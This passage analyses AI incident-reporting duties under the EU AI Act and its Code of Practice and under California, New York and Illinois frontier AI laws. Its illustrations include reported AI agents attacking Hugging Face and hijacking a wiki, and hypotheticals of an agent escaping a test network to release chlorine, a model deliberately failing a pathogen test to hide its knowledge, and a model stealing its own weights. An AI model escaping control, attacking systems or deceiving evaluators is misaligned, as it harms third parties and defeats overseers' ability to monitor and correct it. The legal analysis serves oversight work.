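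The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches is the most important difference, and its legal effect is disputed. The deadline covers cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), including theft by the model itself. Neither appears in the Act's definition of a serious incident. A hostile group that stole a model could gain lasting access to its abilities, even if the theft harmed no one that day.

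The Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions wherever the two conflict. This fits better with reading the Code as shortening the deadline from 15 days to five for breaches that cause one of the four harms than with reading it as adding a new kind of reportable event. The five-day rule would still have a purpose on this narrower reading, because harm to property from a cyberattack would have to be reported sooner than harm from a fire.

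The European Commission takes the wider view of what counts as a serious incident. Its non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include cybersecurity breaches, according to Fischer and Presta, who think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report it, but that future incidents may not be covered. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that even a signatory has no obvious deadline for reporting misbehaviour that causes no concrete harm.

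Only the Act binds every provider. A company that has not signed the Code, or that departs from it, must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident commitment, and Meta declined to sign. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission enforces Article 55 and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A signatory that has suffered a serious breach would therefore be unwise to rely on the narrow reading and leave the breach unreported, even though that reading may well be correct.

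### How a capability finding can still reach the AI Office

The San Francisco company does not have to file an incident report on its biological weapons test, but it may have to give the AI Office much the same information in a Model Report, where signatories of the Code explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable. The European Commission lists Model Reports and serious incident reports as separate submissions.

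The Code requires every signatory to assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and of large-scale cyberattacks. For each risk, the Model Report must include all test results relevant to understanding it, a comparison of the model with and without its safeguards, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An expert-level score on a pathogen test would belong in the report, so the AI Office could see the score, the test method and some of the model's answers.

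The company must provide the Model Report by the time it places the model on the EU market. It can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report and the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, and near misses are one of the Code's examples of such grounds. The AI Office could therefore learn of the foiled nerve agent plot from an updated Model Report, within five business days of the company approving the update. But the company judges for itself whether its case still holds, and the Code allows it a "reasonable" time to finish the update.

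Model Reports have a national security exemption that incident reports lack. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted Model Report unless national security laws that apply to them require redactions. The exemption is not limited to European laws, so if the United States classified part of a model evaluation about nuclear weapons, an American company could withhold that part from the AI Office. The Code permits redactions in incident reports only where other EU law requires them. A company that faced a serious incident involving classified American information might therefore be unable to comply with both the Code and American law.

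None of this helps if the company does not release the model. The Code requires signatories to assess risks throughout development, but the deadline for the first Model Report depends on a release, so a company that finds its model too dangerous to release may never have to submit one.

### Whether the Act covers testing before release

The Act contains two research exclusions, which the Omnibus left unchanged. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development (Eduverse, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. A university's protein model might qualify under Article 2(6), while a company testing a future product would rely on Article 2(8) because its purpose is commercial.

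According to the recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lawmakers wanted to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, and they extended the Act's research exclusion to product-oriented testing. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that scientists may lose this protection and come under the Act if they publish their models on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face alongside a paper.

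The Act's text strongly supports the view that it does not cover pre-release testing. Besides Article 2(8), the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If an unreleased model is not a general-purpose AI model, its developer has no Article 55 duty to report what it does. TNW makes a similar point about the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI blamed mainly on an unreleased internal research model.

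Supporters of a wider reading can point to the last part of Article 2(8), which keeps testing in real-world conditions within the Act. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reports that lawyers and lawmakers disagree about what this means when a model escapes from a supposedly sealed test and affects real systems. The Act's definition of real-world testing favours the companies. It describes temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and an accidental escape is not a test of that kind. But breaking into a stranger's server is not obviously "research, testing or development activity" either, and a court that reads exceptions strictly could hold that the exclusion no longer applies once the model escapes.

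That would deal with Article 2(8) but not with the definition of a general-purpose AI model. On the definition, the regulator's best argument concerns internal use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. A company that already uses an unreleased frontier model to write its software may therefore have placed it on the market without selling it to anyone. The argument is weaker if the company uses the model only outside the Union, for example in San Francisco, because the Act defines putting into service for one's own use as use in the Union.

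Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, and the Code extends incident reporting to "the entire model lifecycle". These provisions suggest that a provider's duties extend back to the period before release. This argument is strongest when the tested model is a version of one already on the market, because the Code treats different versions as the same model for most purposes. It is weaker for a new model that has never had a public version.

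The Act probably does not cover the biological weapons test, which took place inside the company on a model that nobody used for anything else. Whether it covers an escaped model that injures someone is much less clear. The answer may depend on whether a released model took part and whether staff in Europe were already using the unreleased one, facts that outsiders usually can't check. A company that arguably has a duty to report would do better to report and reserve its legal position than to rely on an exclusion that no court has interpreted.

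### Who may read a report

Article 78, the Act's main confidentiality exemption, covers information that authorities obtain under the Act, and Article 55 expressly applies it to reports on general-purpose models. The interests it protects include trade secrets, public and national security, criminal proceedings and classified information, as the European Commission's *Recital 167* confirms. Authorities must keep the information secure and delete it when they no longer need it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*. These rules do not allow a company to withhold a report from the authority on the ground that it is sensitive.

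For a high-risk system, the company reports first to the national authority, which must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, even if the authority has taken no action. If the incident infringes fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights. For a general-purpose model, the company reports directly to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. So in both cases at least one civilian body outside the company learns of the incident, and the Commission can compare incidents across countries.

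Article 78(3) adds a special rule for high-risk biometric, law enforcement, migration and border systems used by police, border, immigration or asylum authorities. If disclosure would jeopardise public and national security interests, an authority that has received confidential information from another must consult that other authority and the organisation that used the system before disclosing the information. After the drowning, the Commission would have to consult the national authority and the border agency before disclosing details of how the classifier searches a river. The Act requires only consultation, so on its face it does not give the border agency a veto.

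The rule excludes "sensitive operational data" from what the authorities may exchange. The Act defines this as data that relates to preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime and could jeopardise criminal proceedings if disclosed. The Commission might therefore learn that the classifier failed but not which smuggling investigation the agency was pursuing. Under Article 78, if the provider is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the system's technical documentation stays on that authority's premises. Staff of the market surveillance authority can still ask to see it, but only if they have suitable security clearance.

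Journalists and researchers can ask for the Commission's copy of a report under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's public-records law, which gives a right of access to EU citizens and to people and organisations based in the Union. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, defence and military matters, or international relations. It does not weigh this harm against the public interest in disclosure, and the Court of Justice allows EU institutions wide discretion in applying this exception. The Commission can also refuse to protect commercial interests or an investigation, but it must then consider whether an overriding public interest favours release.

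California exempts AI incident reports as a class from its public-records law, but the regulation does not. The Commission must give reasons for refusing to release a report and must release any part that no exception covers. It must normally consult the company that wrote the report, and a member state can ask it not to release a document that came from that state. National access law governs copies held by national authorities, so the same report may be easier to obtain in one member state than in another.

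The public may learn that a report exists without learning much about its contents. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that hijacked a German wiki, but TNW found that nobody had explained which legal duty the report was meant to satisfy. Someone who requested the nerve agent report should expect the recipe and the method of bypassing the safeguards to be withheld on public security grounds. The case for releasing the dates is better, and they would show how long the company took to tell the AI Office.

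## Deciding whether US state law requires a report

The US state laws have no counterpart to Article 2(3) that a company could check first. California, New York and Illinois put most of their security limits inside definitions, so a company has to work out whether its event is a "critical safety incident". Half of that definition depends on another defined term, "catastrophic risk". The three states use nearly the same wording, so it makes sense to start with California's SB 53, the only one in force.

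### Who has to report

California requires reports from frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A foundation model learns from a broad data set, produces general output and adapts to many different tasks. The limit to foundation models is enough to exclude much military AI. The drone-image classifier, for example, meets none of these criteria, so its manufacturer would not have to report to California if an American army unit used it and it mistook a bus for a tank.

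A defence contractor that adapts another company's frontier model is probably not a frontier developer, because the law counts the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use. The original developer must still report incidents that pertain to its models. But it may never hear about a failure on a contractor's network, and its reporting period does not start until it discovers the incident.

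### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Intangible property counts, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

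- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evade the control of its developer or user

The list does not include conventional weapons. If a chatbot teaches a man to build a truck bomb and he kills 200 people with it, the deaths do not result from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, because an ordinary explosive is not a chemical weapon and the man carried out the attack himself.

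Cyberattacks count only when the model carries them out largely on its own. If a criminal gang directs a model through an attack on a power grid and approves each step, the gang is in a sense supervising it, and a developer could argue that the attack falls outside the definition even if it causes $2 billion in damage. Others could reply that "meaningful" oversight implies someone who is trying to keep the model in check, but the text doesn't settle which reading is correct.

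Federal hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally gained access without authorisation. Fischer and Presta point out that this is hard to apply to an AI system that acts by itself. Under SB 53, the test is which crime the conduct would be if a human had committed it, and a cyberattack counts whether or not it is a crime. This avoids part of the problem, but murder still depends on intent, and the definition does not specify whose intent a court should imagine.

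### Risks that the definition leaves out

Risk from information in a model's output does not count if the information is publicly accessible, in a substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. The argument that an attacker could have found the same instructions in a library is therefore much stronger under state law than under the EU's draft guidance on causation, where it probably fails. A developer could rely on this exclusion if its model repeated a nerve agent synthesis from a published paper, but not merely because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

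The exclusion is harder to apply when a model collects the steps of a synthesis from forty papers, corrects an error in one and adjusts the quantities to the user's equipment, because every fact was public but the finished plan was not. The exclusion also covers only "information", so it could be read to cover repeating published text but not giving expert judgement, such as working out why a batch failed. In the San Francisco test, the biologists' expert-level grade suggests that the model did more than repeat published text, so the company would be unwise to rely on this exclusion without checking its test records.

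Harm that a model causes in combination with other software counts only if the model materially contributed to it. This condition adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.

The security exclusion covers risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". This means only the US federal government, so the exclusion does not cover a British army unit or a state police force. The activity must also be lawful, which the European clause, Article 2(3), does not require. The exclusion is otherwise broader than the European clause, because the activity need not be military and the model may also have civilian uses.

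Most battlefield mistakes would not be reportable even without this exclusion. If a model recommends the wrong building, an officer approves the strike and 60 people die, the model has not helped with a weapon on the list, acted without human oversight or evaded anyone's control. (If the officer had only ten seconds to approve the target, that might not count as "meaningful" oversight.) The exclusion matters more for cyber operations and nuclear weapons design. Suppose a US command lets an AI agent run an authorised attack on another country's power grid, and the damage exceeds $1 billion. Without the exclusion, the agent's developer might have to describe a secret operation to a state emergency agency. A developer might also have to report a federal laboratory's legal use of its model to help design a nuclear warhead, because that is expert-level help with a nuclear weapon.

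The California statute does not settle whether a private contractor's work for the government is "activity of the federal government". Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act applies regardless of what type of entity does the work. The California Legislature could have used similar words but did not, so the state can argue that the exclusion covers only the government itself. A contractor that runs an operation on an agency's orders could reasonably respond that the operation is still federal activity.

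### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Even a risk that meets the whole definition does not have to be reported as such. The duty covers only critical safety incidents, of which there are four kinds:

| Critical safety incident | Harm required | Do the catastrophic-risk exclusions apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a model's weights | Death or bodily injury | No |
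| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Yes, though the scale is arguable | Yes |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes |

The right-hand column follows from the structure of the act. The federal-activity exclusion is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so it narrows only the kinds of incident whose definitions use that term. The provisions on weight theft and loss of control do not use it. If a US military unit loses control of a frontier model that is steering a drone and the drone injures a soldier, the model's developer has a reportable incident, even if the mission was lawful. The public-information exclusion does not apply to that incident either.

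The California Legislature may not have intended this result, but the text is clear enough that a developer should follow it. A developer could argue that it makes little sense to exempt a lawful federal cyberattack that costs $1 billion and still require a report on one injured soldier. A sensible explanation is that a cyberattack that goes to plan is the government's business, whereas a model that gets out of control in military use may also do so for a civilian customer.

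Under SB 53, a developer must report weight theft only if it "results in" death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service that copies a frontier model could gain a capable tool for cyberattacks, but the developer does not have to report the incident to OES until someone is hurt. The European Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report such a theft, at least on the Commission's wider reading. SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a broader definition of a critical safety incident, which also includes weight theft that causes property damage.

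It is unclear how much harm must occur for an incident to be reportable as catastrophic harm. Suppose an attacker uses a model's expert help to release nerve agent in a railway station, hoping to kill hundreds, and three people die and 20 are seriously injured. On a strict reading, a risk of more than 50 casualties has not materialised, because there were 23. On the opposing view, the harm counts because it came from exactly the event that made the risk catastrophic. The act directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and a law meant to warn the state of AI-assisted biological and chemical attacks would work badly if it did not cover this one, so a developer in that position should report.

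Deception is the only kind of incident that requires no injury or damage, so a capability finding that has harmed no one can qualify only if the model deceived its developer. A model that openly gives expert answers in a pathogen test has deceived nobody, but one that deliberately fails the test to hide what it knows may well have used deception to subvert its developer's monitoring. The act exempts deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but a pathogen test is designed to elicit biological knowledge. The developer would still have to notice that the model was holding back and conclude that the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

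If OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face was reportable, deception was also the most likely reason, since nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. Pho attributes the law's narrow coverage to its history. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader AI safety bill, before signing SB 53.

### Who decides whether federal activity is lawful

Suppose a US military unit uses a frontier model to control a swarm of drones, with no human approving the targets, and the swarm kills 60 people at a wedding. The government calls it a lawful attack on militants, but human rights investigators call it a war crime. If the investigators are right, the developer may have to report the deaths to OES. A lawful attack would not involve a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, so the developer would have no catastrophic harm to report.

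SB 53 does not define "lawful". It could refer only to American law, including whether the president or Congress had authorised the operation, or it could also include the international law of war, which forbids attacks expected to cause civilian deaths out of proportion to the military gain. A strike could comply with one body of law but violate the other. The exclusion is partly redundant for killings, since a killing that is lawful in war is not murder. It matters more for cyberattacks, because the definition counts them whether or not they are crimes.

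The act also does not assign anyone to decide the question. OES reviews the reports it receives but has no procedure for ruling on federal conduct. The developer therefore decides first, probably without seeing the intelligence behind the strike, and it has an obvious reason to accept its customer's word. If it does not report, the state Attorney General could sue for a civil penalty, but would first have to learn of the incident. A court would then have to consider the question, and American courts have often declined to judge the legality of military strikes.

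Whether a report is required may also change over time. If an official inquiry finds a year later that the wedding strike was unlawful, the developer could argue that it has only now discovered a critical safety incident, and that its 15 days to report start with the inquiry's findings. This reading of "discovering" is reasonable, but it leaves the state without a timely warning in just the cases where the government's account was wrong.

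A cautious developer would treat an operation as lawful if the responsible agency has said so and nobody has produced serious evidence to the contrary. If there is such evidence, not reporting becomes riskier, because the act gives developers a good-faith defence for false statements about catastrophic risk but none for failing to report an incident. If the swarm had ignored an order to return before it attacked, the developer would not need to decide whether the operation was lawful, because loss of control that causes death is reportable even during lawful federal activity.

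### When a federal contract overrides California's law

Under section 5(d), California's SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with what a developer's federal contract requires. Unlike the federal-activity exclusion, this clause applies to the whole act. It can remove the duties to report a loss of control or a theft of model weights, send risk summaries, and publish transparency reports.

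The clearest conflict would come from a contract term that forbids the developer to tell anyone outside the agency about the model's performance or failures, because the developer could not obey it and also report to OES. A term that allows disclosure with the agency's written consent would conflict only if the agency refused or did not answer in time. Neither a promise to tell the agency first nor a standard confidentiality clause with an exception for legally required disclosures would conflict.

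The exemption applies only "to the extent" that the contract conflicts with the law, so if a contract bars only classified details, the developer can often still file a report that leaves them out. A California incident report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened and whether the incident was associated with internal use. The contract must also be between the federal body and the frontier developer itself. Many military users could get a model through a defence contractor instead, and a secrecy term in the contractor's agreement with the developer would not trigger the exemption.

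Outsiders would have trouble finding out whether a developer has relied on section 5(d). The contract may be classified or unpublished. The developer does not have to tell OES that it is relying on the clause, although a developer that wants to follow a federal reporting standard instead of California's must declare this to OES. Because incident reports are exempt from the public-records law, a journalist cannot tell whether a report was filed or a contract prevented it. OES itself may be unable to tell whether a contract prevented a report or no incident occurred, since it receives no report in either case.

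The clause is not limited to contracts signed before the law took effect, or to terms that protect security. An agency and a developer could therefore avoid part of the state's law by agreeing to a new secrecy term. A court might refuse to honour a term written purely for that purpose, and the word "strictly" supports a narrow reading, but nobody could make these arguments without seeing the contract.

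### California's deadlines and penalties

As enacted, California's law gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, which may be long after the incident occurred. A committee analysis for the State Assembly instead described the deadline as running from the incident itself. The developer can file an amended report if it learns more.

The 24-hour warning about imminent danger does not have to go to OES, so a developer that has called the police should still file with OES by the 15-day deadline.

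The 24-hour duty applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. Suppose a developer reads a user's conversations and realises that the user has made a nerve agent with the model's help and plans to release it tomorrow. Nobody has been hurt, the model is under control and it has not deceived its developer. As written, the act does not require the developer to call the police, though any sensible company would.

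A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but do not face this penalty. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be about $15 million.

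### How a capability finding reaches the state

The San Francisco company's pathogen test is not a critical safety incident, but OES may still learn of the finding through a quarterly summary. Large developers must send OES these summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* directs developers to the same confidential portal for both the summaries and incident reports.

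Whether the test result belongs in the summary depends on what the company was assessing. If it was assessing whether employees or the model itself could misuse the model's capabilities inside the company, the pathogen score is clearly relevant. If it tested the model only to decide whether customers could safely use it, the company could say that it was assessing release, not internal use. That distinction would be weak for a model that staff already use every day. The law also requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage risk from internal use, and the state can penalise a company that does not follow its own framework.

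Another weakness is that OES may not receive a result until three months after the test. A company that sent its last summary on 31 March and completes its pathogen test on 1 April can wait until the end of June to report it. Even then, OES receives only a summary and has no right under this provision to the full test record.

The public may learn something from the summary of risk assessments that a large developer must publish by the time it deploys a model. The summary is part of a transparency report, which must also cover the assessments' results and the role of any outside evaluators. This rule also covers a model built only for the Pentagon, because the act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use. Giving a model to a laboratory mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so it requires no report.

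The federal-activity exclusion also narrows these documents. Because they concern catastrophic risk, a developer can leave out its assessment of what the armed forces might lawfully do with a model, but must still include the risk that a terrorist might misuse it.

### New York and Illinois

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as a common regulatory template, so how California handles the shared definitions matters elsewhere. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) makes the same argument about California's implementation choices in general. But the statutes differ enough on military matters to change whether a report is required.

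| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline runs from | Discovery of the incident | A determination that it occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred |
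| Federal-activity exclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Federal-contract clause | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the bill that put the RAISE Act into its present form, repeats California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, including the exclusion for lawful federal activity, but omits California's contract clause, section 5(d). The Illinois General Assembly also copied the exclusion and left out the contract clause. A developer whose Pentagon contract forbids disclosure may therefore be excused in California but still owe reports in New York and Illinois, unless federal law overrides those duties.

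Both states also define a "person" who can be a developer as nongovernmental, so a federal agency that trained its own frontier model would have no duty under either state's law, whether or not its activities were lawful. California's AI chapter does not define "lawful". New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a model that runs solely on a military network in another state might not be covered. New York's law also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

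In New York, the start of the 72 hours is ambiguous, a problem that does not arise in Illinois. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives two starting points, joined by "or", and does not specify that the earlier one governs. A developer might claim that it has 72 hours from the end of its internal review, even if it had strong evidence a week before. That reading would make the "reasonable belief" test nearly pointless, so it is safer to count from the earlier date.

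On 10 November 2026, New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust opened an online portal to receive reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and large developers must register by 1 January 2027. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that operates without the required disclosure statement risks a further penalty of $1,000 a day.

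New York and Illinois require the same quarterly summaries of internal-use risk as California, but give their regulators slightly more control over the timing. A developer in California can set a different schedule as long as it is reasonable. In New York the developer needs the office's agreement, and the Illinois agency has a similar power.

### One incident under all three laws

Suppose a San Francisco company with $2 billion in annual revenue gives an AI agent a hacking exercise in March 2027. The agent runs on a frontier model that customers in New York and Illinois already use. It breaks out of the test network, reaches the control system of a chemical plant in Illinois and opens a valve, releasing chlorine gas that injures two workers. The incident is reportable in all three states because it is a loss of control that has caused bodily injury. It does not count as a catastrophic risk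 that has materialised, because two injuries are far below the threshold.

| Date | What happens | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March | The agent opens the valve. The company does not know. | No deadline has started. |
| Thursday 4 March | An engineer finds traffic that left the test network. | The company has evidence of a loss of control but not of an injury, so probably no deadline has started. |
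| Friday 5 March, 2 pm | The plant's operator calls about the injuries, and the times match the company's logs. The agent still has access to the valves. | The 24-hour deadline starts, as do the 72 hours in Illinois and, on the safer reading, in New York. California's 15 days start too. |
| Saturday 6 March, 2 pm | | The company must have told an appropriate authority, such as the local police, about the imminent danger. |
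| Monday 8 March, 2 pm | | Reports are due in Illinois and, on the safer reading, in New York. |
| Wednesday 10 March, 10 am | An internal review formally concludes that this was a critical safety incident. | New York's 72 hours start here if a determination governs. |
| Saturday 13 March, 10 am | | The latest arguable deadline in New York. |
| Saturday 20 March | | The report to California's OES is due. |
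| Wednesday 31 March | The company sends its quarterly summaries. | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, including what the escape revealed, goes to all three states. |

One call to the local police on 6 March would probably satisfy the 24-hour rule in all three laws. The company should file the other reports without waiting for its review to finish, since each state lets it amend them later.

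If the exercise had been part of a lawful Pentagon programme, these deadlines would be the same, because the federal-activity exclusion does not apply to loss of control. A contract that barred the company from telling anyone outside the Pentagon about the agent's failures could remove the duty to report to California by 20 March. Unless federal law overrode the state duties, the company would still have to report to New York and Illinois by 8 March, even though doing so would break the contract.

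## Who may read a report filed with a US state

State officials decide who else sees a report after a company files it, and the public has no right to a copy. In the chlorine leak example, an escaped AI agent injures two workers at an Illinois plant. The agent's San Francisco developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) an incident report and a quarterly summary of its internal-use risk assessments, and the summary is kept more confidential.

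### Inside the Office of Emergency Services

The portal that receives both documents belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, Cal OES's unit for cyber threats. Cal OES must review every incident report from developers, but it does not have to review reports from the public.

SB 53 sets no special limit on who inside OES may read ordinary incident reports. But OES must take all necessary precautions to ensure that only staff with a specific need to know can read "any reports related to internal use of frontier models". SB 53 does not define "specific need to know". In security work, it usually means that a person must need the document for a particular task, regardless of seniority. A biologist whom OES asks to assess the San Francisco company's pathogen test would qualify, but the head of wildfire response would not.

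The phrase "related to internal use" may also cover some incident reports, because the reporting form asks whether the incident was associated with internal use. The chlorine leak began with an internal exercise, so OES would be wise to restrict both documents.

These limits work only if the office can enforce them. Three trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, warned lawmakers that criminals and foreign adversaries would want the summaries, and that weak protection "could unintentionally make us less safe". The worry is reasonable, since one office will hold risk summaries from every large developer. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), OES's running costs under the act may reach the low millions of dollars a year, with significant one-time costs for computer systems. How OES will triage what it receives is still to be decided,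 and Ziosi counts this among the design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

### Passing a report to the rest of government

OES or the state Attorney General may send incident reports and reports from protected employees to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. When they do, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

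SB 53 requires an official to consider the risk to national security before sharing a report, but the official may still share it. The law does not require the official to write down reasons, warn the developer or hear its objections. But every factor it lists counts against sharing. The list omits the severity of the incident and the recipient's ability to prevent another one, so the text gives a cautious official more support for withholding a report than for sending it.

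The list of recipients also omits other states and private companies, so OES has no express power to send the chlorine report to Illinois or to the plant's owner. OES could probably still warn them by phone, because the clause covers the reports themselves and not every fact in them.

The clause does not mention internal-use summaries. On the natural reading, OES cannot use this power to forward the pathogen finding to the state's public health department, the agency best placed to judge it. OES could argue that the need-to-know rule refers to "personnel" without specifying whose, so an outside biologist might count. Another statute may help with cyber findings. According to the text on CounselStack, it directs the California Cybersecurity Integration Center to share cyber threat information, including information from private companies, with the US Department of Homeland Security. A summary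 describing a model's hacking ability might reach Homeland Security that way, but one about a pathogen would not.

California's exemption does not protect a copy held by a federal agency. That copy falls under the federal Freedom of Information Act, and a state legislature cannot add exemptions to that act. The agency could withhold classified material, confidential commercial information and some law enforcement records, but it would have to release any other part that it could reasonably separate. A journalist who cannot get the chlorine report from OES might therefore get a redacted version from a federal agency, unless that agency has classified the contents. The developer would have a good argument for keeping its technical details confidential, but a weaker one for the date and the number of people injured.

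A copy of a report sent to California lawmakers falls under a separate open-records act, because the California Public Records Act does not cover the Legislature's own papers. The separate act has its own grounds for refusing disclosure.

### Why a records request to OES fails

The California Public Records Act makes a state agency's documents public unless an exemption applies. If no specific exemption fits, the agency can still withhold a document by showing that, on the facts of the case, the public interest in withholding it clearly outweighs the public interest in releasing it. A court can review the agency's decision. For the chlorine report, OES would probably have to release the date and the fact that two workers were hurt, but could black out the route the agent took to the valve.

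California's SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from public records requests: critical safety incident reports submitted to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), reports of catastrophic-risk assessments from internal use of AI models, and reports from protected employees. OES does not have to weigh the public interest in disclosing these documents or release the harmless parts.

The finding required by the state constitution gives only two reasons for the exemption: disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It does not mention candour or trade secrets. The second reason applies only while the response is under way, but the exemption has no end date. In the case of the chlorine leak, the response ends once the company has shut down the agent and the plant has secured its valves.

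The exemption covers only the state's copy of a report. The developer may publish its own account, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the injured workers may talk to anyone. Officials can also comment. Pho reports that the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The clause frees OES from a duty to disclose incident reports but does not forbid it to release them voluntarily. Trade secret law might forbid it, though, and the office has told filers that their submissions are confidential.

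SB 53's exemption covers reports submitted to OES, so it does not apply to a 24-hour warning about imminent danger that a developer gives to the police instead. The police can usually withhold the warning as part of an investigation.

### Whether the exemption needs to be this broad

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the pathogen summary, because the danger of releasing the details probably outweighs any public interest in reading them. But California law already gave OES ways to protect such details. The general records act, in a 2019–2020 text on LegiPlex, exempts the office's records of intelligence information and security procedures, and the balancing test would probably cover most of the rest.

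The blanket exemption assures a developer when it files that no judge will reweigh the matter two years later. It also spares OES staff from checking a weapons report line by line, when a sentence they miss cannot be taken back once it is released. These are good reasons to exempt documents that describe how to make or release a weapon, but poor reasons to exempt the chlorine report, because it need contain only four short items and everyone who was there already knows about the harm.

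The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is weaker than it looks. Reporting is compulsory, so secrecy should matter less to whether a company reports than to how much it writes. SB 53 asks only for "a short and plain statement", and a company that feared publicity could write just two sentences. But confidentiality may not keep the report from the readers a company fears most. OES can pass it to the Attorney General, who can sue for penalties, and an injured worker who sues can ask a court to order the developer to produce its own copy. SB 53 does not make the report privileged in litigation.

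Despite these benefits, the exemption has a drawback in that it has no override. Suppose three developers report that the same kind of safeguard has failed, OES does nothing, and a fourth failure kills 30 people. Under the ordinary test, the case for disclosure would be about as strong as possible. Under SB 53, the victims' families cannot obtain the three earlier reports through a records request, even 20 years later. They would have to persuade a legislator to ask for the reports, or hope that OES chose to release them.

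New York law already contains both approaches. All records of the state's Public Transportation Safety Board are public except for listed categories, according to Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*. Cities and public authorities must report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Municipal Law Section 995-B* exempts those reports entirely from disclosure. An AI incident can resemble a train crash, a cyber incident, or both. The victims of the chlorine leak want an explanation, as victims of a train crash do, but the agent's route into the control system is the kind of detail found in cyber reports. All three states with AI reporting laws exempt the whole report, which is hard to justify when officials could separate the explanation from the sensitive technical details.

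### What the annual report can reveal

The public can see an anonymised yearly digest instead of the reports. OES must send the digest to the Legislature and the Governor from 1 January 2027, and each edition covers the incidents OES has reviewed since the previous one. SB 53 does not expressly require OES to post the digest online, but anyone can request it because it is not one of the exempt documents.

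Cal OES had not published its first report to the Legislature by August 2026. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, gave 1 January 2027 as the first due date and listed no filing. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* also showed nothing under 2026. Nobody outside government can yet judge how much detail the office intends to give.

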